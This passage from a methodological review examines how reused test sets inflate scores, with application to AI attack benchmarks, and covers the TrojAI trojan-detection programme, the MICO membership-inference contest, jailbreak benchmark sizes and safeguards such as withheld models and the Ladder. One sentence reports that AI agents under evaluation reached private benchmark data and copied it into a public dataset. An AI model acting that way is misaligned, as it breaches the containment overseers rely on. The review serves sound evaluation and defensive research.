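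### A high score from random guesses

Blum and Hardt show with a simple example that scores really can become this misleading. A contest has 12,000 items with hidden yes/no labels, and the public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them. A participant who knows nothing about the task does the following:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. Answer each item by a majority vote of the kept lists.

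By luck, a kept list is right on about 50.6% of the public items. The vote adds up these small advantages, while the random errors largely cancel. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's public score can exceed 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The other 8,000 items had no influence on which lists the participant kept, so the vote is right on only half of them. The table gives approximate expected scores, calculated with the normal distribution.

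| Random lists | Best single list, public items | Vote, public items | Vote, other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 500 | 52.4% | 57.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% | 50% |

The overfitting comes from combining many scores into one entry, which inflates the result much more than picking the best list does. Only this final entry depends on earlier scores, so severe overfitting doesn't require a long series of adjustments. The effect is larger on small tests. With 150 public items, a vote based on 100 random lists would get about 67% of the items right.

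An ordinary analysis can overfit held-out data by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none of which had any relation to the labels. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both sets. A simple classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had used the same held-out examples to select the variables and to measure the classifier. Few contests would allow close to 10,000 such checks on held-out data.

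### New test sets for old image benchmarks

If real researchers overfitted this badly, the most popular benchmarks in machine learning would be nearly useless. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes one such benchmark, with 50,000 test images and hundreds of published results, and estimates that unpublished tuning queried the test set thousands more times.

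In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested for overfitting on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost ten years of intensive use. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labelling instructions, and ran old and new classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Random error was only about one point, so the fall must have come from overfitting to the original images or from a difference between the old and new images.

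To separate these causes, Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers. The later ones came after more years of tuning on the same test, so overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the better classifiers lost less. The table compares the best classifier on each original test with a much older network.

| Test | Best classifier | Older network | Lead |
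|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 98.4% | 88.5% | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10, new | 95.5% | 77.5% | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, original | 82.9% | 56.5% | 26.4 |
| ImageNet, new | 72.2% | 44.0% | 28.2 |

Across all the classifiers, each point of improvement on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

Part of this widening occurs because classifiers that score close to 100% have little room between them, and a harder test spreads them out. Recht and colleagues also analyse the accuracies on a scale based on the normal distribution, which reduces this problem. On that scale, the CIFAR-10 lead is 0.94 on both tests, and the ImageNet lead shrinks slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74. The newer classifiers therefore kept nearly all their advantage but didn't really increase it.

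Recht and colleagues attribute most of the fall in accuracy to harder images. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how reliably paid workers had matched each image to its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least reliable matches and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most reliable matches. Small choices in data collection can therefore shift scores by 14 points without any tuning. But workers had matched images to labels about as reliably in the lowest-scoring version as in the original test, so this measure doesn't explain why its images were harder for the classifiers.

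As Recht and colleagues point out, the design also can't detect overfitting that lowers every classifier's score by the same amount. Such overfitting would make published accuracies too high but wouldn't change the gains of one method over another.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the public and private scores come from two parts of one test set. If the split is random, the parts differ only by chance, so a systematic drop from public to private scores suggests overfitting from reuse of the public part.

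In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting, referring to blog and forum posts about individual contests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and final results of more than one hundred Kaggle contests. They were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had already examined a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. There were 3,600 public and 8,400 private items. The leading 50 entries did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. When Blum and Hardt repeatedly split the private items at random, differences of this size were common.

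They also tested whether the top public entry was better than the next nine. On the private data, only the eighth- and ninth-place entries differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple comparisons. The order of the leaders can therefore change on new items even if nobody has overfitted, so a fall in rank is weak evidence of overfitting.

### SF20K: the public leader finishes fourth

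Two contests from 2025 seem less reassuring, although neither involved attacks. *SF20K Competition 2025* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which programs answered questions about amateur short films. Teams could submit three times a day to a public test. The final ranking used one submission per team on films released during the contest. One track allowed models of any size, and the other allowed only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the three teams that had public and final scores in both tracks.

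| Team | Any size, public | Any size, final | Small models, public | Small models, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WXYZ | 49.0% | 65.7% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
| sudook | 53.1% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 44.8% |
| R&T | 55.9% | 58.5% | 46.4% | 42.4% |

R&T led the public ranking for models of any size but finished fourth. Ghermi and colleagues take this as support for using new films to prevent overfitting. But all five ranked teams in that track scored higher on the new films, by 2.6 to 19.0 points, so changes in the films, the teams' programs or both must have outweighed any overfitting.

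Easier films alone are an unlikely explanation, because the small-model entries hardly improved on average. Larger models may have coped better with the new films, or teams may have improved their programs after their best public submission. WXYZ's final entry in the unrestricted track included a large Google model, but its public score in that track was only 0.7 points above its small-model score, which would make sense if WXYZ added the large model after that score.

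R&T lost ground to both other teams in both tracks. It had also compared many models on the public test, a common source of selection bias. But its public lead over sudook was only 2.8 points. If the public test consisted of the benchmark's 979 questions, each score had a standard error of about 1.6 points, so R&T may never have had a real lead.

### AssetOpsBench: eleven tasks

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested programs that handle maintenance requests for industrial equipment. In the planning track, teams improved the instructions for dividing a request into steps, and in the execution track they improved the code that carried out the steps. The organisers took each team's best submission on 11 public tasks and ran it on 11 hidden ones.

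| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carried no information about hidden performance. Thirteen teams are too few to establish that, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. We would also expect a correlation near zero from such a short test, even without overfitting. Each task is worth 9.1 points, so the public leader's fall from 72.7 to 45.5 amounts to three tasks. A program that passes half the tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected correlation between two independent tests would be 5²/(5² + 15²), or 0.1.

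The average fall of 11.3 points in the planning track is harder to dismiss. Participants never saw the wording of the tasks, so they could overfit to them only through the feedback. After every submission, they received six yes/no marks for each of the 11 tasks, which is more detailed than the number of tasks passed, which has only 12 possible values.

Harder hidden tasks could also explain the fall, but they do not seem to have been much harder overall. The execution entries were scored on the same hidden tasks and lost only 1.4 points on average. Patel and colleagues describe the hidden tasks as involving unseen classes of equipment, but the published list consists mostly of small variations on the public tasks, such as a request for data on Chiller 3 instead of Chiller 6.

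One planning entry, whose code was equivalent to the organisers' starter template, fell from a public score of 72.7 to a hidden score of 54.5. Tuning can't explain that fall, although luck in the public run could. No planning entry had a higher public score than the template, so none had a public gain that could disappear on the hidden tasks. Among three heavily modified entries with similar public scores, one passed one more hidden task than the template, one passed the same number and one passed one fewer.

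### When the reassuring results apply to attacks

The studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle contests should apply best to attack benchmarks with many items. With 50,000 items, the standard error of a success rate near one half is 0.2 points, so even extensive tuning can gain little by fitting noise. Overfitting to the items should be modest in the Poisoned Chalice competition, which had 25,000 withheld files for StarCoder2, and in TA-Bench, which scored its image attacks on 5,000 photographs. Jailbreak benchmarks are much smaller, and with 150 requests the standard error is 4.1 points. A vote among random lists would inflate the score roughly 18 times as much with 150 items as with 50,000.

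Similarity between methods also gives some protection against overfitting, because errors that methods share hardly affect the measured gain of one over another. Recht and colleagues found that many CIFAR-10 classifiers made the same mistakes, and Blum and Hardt concluded the same about the best entries in the photo contest. This protects comparisons between small variations on one attack more than comparisons between very different attacks. Researchers may also have limited overfitting by acting only on clear improvements, which is the idea behind Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a leaderboard rule discussed in the next section.

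An attack benchmark also reuses its target models. These models are part of the test, whereas the classifier in an image benchmark is the entry being scored. A team that tunes an attack on one model for months therefore has a sample of one target model, however many requests it uses. Among the text strings that Meade and colleagues tested, the effective ones carried over to new requests but often not to new models. The result for new requests is consistent with the 2019 studies, but those studies contain no evidence about new target models.

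Randomness between runs is another source of error. Language models often give different answers to the same request, as the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues showed, whereas a trained image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture. A team can therefore raise its best score by submitting an unchanged program several times. On a small set of requests, this could produce an apparent gain of several points.

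The size of the claimed gain also matters. In the table above, the best ImageNet classifier scores 26 points higher than the older network, far more than tuning on 50,000 images was likely to add by chance. A new attack's 3-point lead on 150 requests may be no larger than what tuning could add by chance.

The organisers of attack contests could measure overfitting directly, as Roelofs and colleagues did. In the European Space Agency's trigger contest, they could compare each team's best public submission with its earlier ones on both the public and private triggers, to see how much of the public improvement carried over to the private set.

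## Safeguards: withheld models, repeated tests and their limits

Comparing public and private scores, as on Kaggle, can reveal overfitting to the test items, but not whether an attack depends on the model it was tuned on, because both scores come from that model. To test for that dependence, organisers need a withheld target model and clear rules for using it.

### What a fixed withheld model requires

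The organisers should choose the model before they see any submissions. If they try five models and report one, their choice can make the attacks look better or worse than they are. They can prove that they chose in advance by publishing a hash of the model file beforehand. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. They should add a secret random number to the file before hashing it, so that teams can't identify the model by calculating the hashes of public models until one matches.

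All entrants have to use the same model under the same conditions, including the checkpoint, number format, chat template and input length limit. A model behind a commercial service is a poor choice because the provider may change it between two teams' runs, while saved weights stay the same.

Teams must not be able to tune on a withheld model, even indirectly through scores, as they could in the CVPR 2026 challenge. They can also tune on a close relative instead, so a model's 3-billion-parameter version is only partly withheld from a team that has the 7-billion-parameter version.

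The organisers must also state whether teams may refit their methods to the withheld model before final scoring. They can forbid refitting, allow it without labels, or supply labelled examples. Without a stated rule, readers can't tell whether a score reflects transfer or successful refitting, as with SERSEM's score on Mellum-4B.

If a gain persists on a withheld model and on new data, it probably didn't come from lucky selection on the old data or from a quirk of the development model. It could still come from leakage that the old and new data share, or from a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

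A test on a single withheld model also depends heavily on chance. If true gains vary between models as much as in the first section's example, a method with no overfitting would lose 0.042 or more from one model to another about one time in six. A method that loses 0.04 on average through overfitting would show no loss about as often.

### Many withheld models: MICO and TrojAI

With more withheld models, these chance differences average out. Two projects, MICO and TrojAI, have used this design on a large scale. Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* describes the Microsoft Membership Inference Competition (MICO), which ended in January 2023. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started the TrojAI programme in 2020, and the standards institute NIST ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's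 final results.

TrojAI tests detectors of attacks, so its results don't show how well the attacks themselves transfer. An attack benchmark could still separate its models the way TrojAI does.

| | MICO, each scenario | TrojAI, images, February 2021 | TrojAI, language, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released with answers | 100 | 1,007 | 12 |
| Models for the live leaderboard | 50 | 288 | 12 |
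| Models for the final check | 50 | 288 | none |
| Teams received the scored models | yes, without answers | no | no |

MICO had 2,400 models across twelve scenarios. Nine scenarios each paired one kind of data (images, tables or text) with one of three levels of privacy protection during training. The other three gave teams extra information about the training data. For each leaderboard model and each final model, teams had to decide which of 200 examples were in its training data.

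Microsoft gave the teams all 200 models in each scenario and withheld only the answers for 100 of them. A team could therefore examine the final models and adjust any part of its method that didn't need labels, so these models were not withheld in the sense used here. This matters less for membership inference than for most tests, because a real attacker also has access to the target model.

If gains vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.03, this variation gives an average over 50 independent models a standard error of about 0.004. But the models in a MICO scenario were made with the same recipe. In the image track, for instance, all were four-layer networks trained on one image collection. Averaging over 50 such models reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs, but a method that works only on small image classifiers would still pass the test.

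One anonymous participant, tianjian10, won all four tracks with a version of LiRA, using the 100 labelled models in each scenario as reference models. The method evidently worked on several kinds of data when labelled models of the same kind were available. Microsoft's announcement lists the winners but no scores, so it doesn't show how much of any leaderboard gain carried over to the final.

TrojAI withheld its scored models from the teams. Each team submitted a program, which NIST ran on its own computers. NIST also required official entries to be able to retrain on a new set of similar models. Over the programme, the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

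TrojAI calls its leaderboard models the test set and its final models the holdout set. Teams could submit a program roughly every 12 hours and see its test score, so only the holdout set could serve as a held-out evaluation.

### TrojAI's results on withheld and different models

In the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues compared the errors of several teams' detectors on the released models and on two withheld sets, test and holdout. The detectors often did better on the released models than on either withheld set. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the released models and poorly on the withheld ones. Its fifth submission did worse on the released models but well enough on the withheld ones to meet the round's target.

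Scores on the test set were not significantly better than scores on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not overfitted to the leaderboard. A separate analysis of 14 strong detectors supports this, since their accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average between the two sets of withheld models. But combining several detectors improved results on the test models and did not reliably improve them on the holdout models, so some gains were less certain.

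The detectors were much less reliable on models from other rounds. The team ARM-UCSD did well on the December 2020 round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. The organisers meant the rounds to become harder, which could explain its poor results on the later round but not on the earlier one. Another team, TrinitySRITrojAI, did well in February 2021 with detectors that performed poorly on both earlier rounds. Entries from a third team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, did well in February 2021 and on one earlier round, and reasonably on the other. A holdout set built in the same way as the released models would not have shown these differences.

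There is less evidence on new architectures. For the same 14 detectors, a model's architecture changed detection accuracy by only 0.54 percentage points on average. But Reese and colleagues had selected these detectors for their good overall results, so a detector that failed on several architectures would probably have been excluded. The analysis also doesn't separate new architectures from those found among the released models. The final report warns that a technique for examining weights that suits one architecture may need considerable changes for another.

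A more direct test withholds each architecture in turn. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) did this with six image-classifier architectures, training a detector on models of five and testing it on the sixth. The detector generalised well, according to the paper. But the six included two ResNets and two DenseNets, so in four of the six tests the detector had trained on an architecture from the same family as the withheld one. The design also requires training the detector six times. The detector's developers ran this test themselves.

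Organisers can also select withheld models by the same rules as the released ones. In TrojAI's language round of April 2024, a model with trojans qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.0 on the test models. Reese and colleagues then tried these detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to chance. In a question-answering round from 2023, a similar change lowered the AUC of the typical submission by less than 0.05.

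A set of twelve models gives only a rough estimate, but larger sets take a lot of computing time to train. A TrojAI image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, so 288 holdout models would take 1,440 to 2,880 hours. Microsoft needed about 600 processor hours for all 2,400 MICO models. TrojAI had no holdout set for language models with billions of parameters.

### Other safeguards and their costs

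Organisers should run the baselines themselves, on the same items and with the same settings as the new methods, so that a difference in set-up is not mistaken for a gain. This takes computing time. For a fair comparison, they should also spend time tuning the baselines on the development set, because a team that has spent months adjusting its own method can easily beat a baseline with default settings.

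A blind baseline detects leakage only through cues that its classifier can use. It needs little computation but usually some labelled examples. The arrangement of a test can also give away answers, and a classifier that looks only at individual items would not detect this. In their contest on radioactive sources, Anderson-Cook and colleagues mixed the public and private items in random order and used unequal numbers of each source type so that teams could not exploit the order or the counts.

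JBDistill's results suggest that developing a method on several models makes it less likely to depend on any one of them. But each additional model increases the computing time for each variant and leaves one fewer model to withhold, which matters when suitable models are scarce, as they were for the Poisoned Chalice competition.

Organisers can also reserve new conditions for the final test. Anderson-Cook and colleagues put half of their simulated street layouts in the training data, three quarters in the public test and all of them in the private test, so the winning program had to work on streets that no team had been able to tune for. To have enough suitable data, they started with a pool ten times as large as the final contest data. A lower private score is harder to interpret here because the private items are deliberately harder. Running the baselines on both sets shows how much of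 the fall comes from difficulty.

Submission limits reduce what a team can learn from the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt describe how a vote among random guesses can inflate a score. This inflation grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions, so cutting the limit from 400 to 100 halves it. When a team simply selects its best variant, the same cut lowers the upper bound on inflation, σ√(2 ln k), by only 12%.

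Limiting repeated tests gives teams fewer chances to find faults in their programs. TrojAI partly made up for this with a separate server where teams could debug their programs using a few released models. A team could also get around the limit by opening several accounts, so TrojAI made this harder by requiring an institutional contact for every team.

The most reliable protection against selection bias is a final test that the organisers run once, on one fixed version of each method. But they can't reuse its data and models in the same way for the next contest, and a program that crashes may get no second chance. Organisers can allow technical repairs if they reveal no scores during the process. TrojAI's organisers later kept its rounds open and tested on the holdout set whenever they wanted to check for overfitting. Such repeated use does no harm as long as the results don't influence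 later submissions.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, the leaderboard rule that Blum and Hardt proposed, gives teams feedback only when they make a clear improvement. It works as follows for a success rate:

1. The organisers set a margin η, for example 2 percentage points.
2. They score each new submission but compare it privately with the team's best displayed score.
3. If it is better by more than η, they display the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
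4. Otherwise, they display the old score again.

Suppose a team's displayed score is 60%. If its next submission scores 61%, the leaderboard still shows 60%. A submission that scores 62.7% changes the display to 62%.

This rule blocks the vote among random guesses, which depends on learning which lists scored slightly above 50%. With 4,000 public items, a random list's score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so only about one list in 175 would exceed 50% by more than 2 points. For nearly all lists, the participant would see an unchanged score and learn almost nothing.

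As in the previous section, the error bound depends on how many different series of scores a team could see. Under the Ladder, the displayed score can change only about 1/η times, so far fewer series are possible. For t submissions on n items, the probability that the displayed score differs from the true score of the team's best submission by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1).

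This guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and 100 submissions, even the best margin, about 7 points, only keeps the error within about 20 points with 95% probability. The bound covers any strategy a team could use, and most teams would cause far less error.

Blum and Hardt's experiments are more encouraging. When they deliberately tried to inflate the scores, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores had only a small bias. On submissions to the Kaggle photo contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's rule. They used a version that sets the margin automatically by requiring a statistically significant improvement.

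The Ladder hides small but real improvements. With a margin of 2 points, a team that improves its method by 1 point three times sees no change until the third improvement. A participant can also weaken the protection by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also addresses only the reuse of test items, so an attack that depends on one target model can make large improvements on that model and climb the leaderboard just as easily.

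### A two-by-two report

Organisers can find where a gain was lost by testing the new method and the strongest baseline on each combination of old and new requests with old and new models. The old requests and model were available during development, and the new ones were withheld. In the invented example below, there are 1,000 old and 1,000 new requests, and each method makes one attempt per request on each model. The table gives the new method's gain over the baseline in attack success rate, in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

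| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9.0 (6.2 to 11.8) | 8.0 (5.2 to 10.8) |
| New model | 2.0 (−0.6 to 4.6) | 1.2 (−1.3 to 3.7) |

The intervals are for the paired gain, which uses the fact that both methods faced the same requests. Let b be the number of requests on which only the new method succeeded and c the number on which only the baseline did. For n requests,

gain = (b − c)/n, and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

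In the top left cell, b is 150 and c is 60. The gain is 90/1,000, or 9.0 points, with a standard error of 1.42 points. The values of b and c are 142 and 62 in the top right cell, 95 and 75 in the bottom left, and 90 and 78 in the bottom right. Requests on which both methods succeeded or both failed don't affect the gain.

Nearly all the loss here comes from changing the model. Switching to new requests reduces the gain by 1.0 point on the old model and 0.8 on the new one, and either drop could easily be due to chance. Switching to a new model reduces the gain by 7.0 points on the old requests and 6.8 on the new ones. Even if we treat the errors in the two cells as independent, the 95% interval for the 6.8-point loss runs from about 3 to 10.5 points.

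Now suppose that the top row were 9.0 and 1.0, and the bottom row 8.5 and 0.8. The gain would then depend on the old requests, whichever model the attacker used. The released requests might have a peculiarity that suits the new method, or the authors might have selected a variant that happened to do well on them. If the bottom left cell were 1.5, the gain would exist only for the old requests on the old model, as one would expect if the authors had selected a variant that happened to do well on that combination. The cell for the old requests and the new model distinguishes these two cases, which the three-row table in the first section could not do.

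All four gains in the table may be high if the old and new data share the same leakage. In membership inference, the old files can appear in the bottom row only if the organisers know which of those files the new model trained on. The intervals cover only chance variation in the requests, not in the choice of models. If true gains vary between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, two randomly chosen models would differ by 6.8 points or more in about one case in nine.

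Testing more new models and reporting each in its own row would show how unusual the old model is. Researchers can also develop the method again on the new model and test it on both. If the gain is then high on the new model and low on the old one, tuning is the likely cause. If the gain is still higher on the old model, that model is probably easier to attack this way. This check doubles the development work, so it makes sense mainly for methods that researchers can tune automatically.

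### Secrecy and ageing

A withheld test has to stay secret, so outsiders can't look for wrong labels or repeat the evaluation. Publishing the answers after a contest solves this but turns the test into development data for every later method. Microsoft planned to release the MICO data as a public benchmark with a continuing leaderboard, which would eventually need new models.

Secret data can also leak during a contest. NIST ran TrojAI entries on virtual machines without a network connection, so a program could not send the withheld models elsewhere. Giving the teams these models would have been easier for everyone, but Reese and colleagues note that people could then have inspected them by hand. NIST returned both scores and log files to the teams. Organisers who return logs need to limit what a program can write in them, since the program could include details of the withheld models.

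AI agents make containment harder. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* that agents under evaluation reached private benchmark data in July 2026 and copied some of it into a public dataset.

A withheld model becomes outdated even if it stays secret. TrojAI began with small image classifiers and added large language models only after Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. TrojAI's models had up to 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that still need work. They also found that weight-based detectors tend to do worse as models grow, so a high score on the early rounds is weak evidence that a detector works on current systems.

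Replacing the withheld models regularly keeps a test relevant but makes scores from different years hard to compare. If a new attack scores 50% on this year's model and an older one scored 60% on last year's, this year's model may simply be more resistant. Organisers can avoid this problem by rerunning the older attacks and the baselines on each new model, but only if the contest collected working programs rather than just answers. TrojAI kept its entries as self-contained programs, so NIST could test detectors from 2020 on models from 2021.
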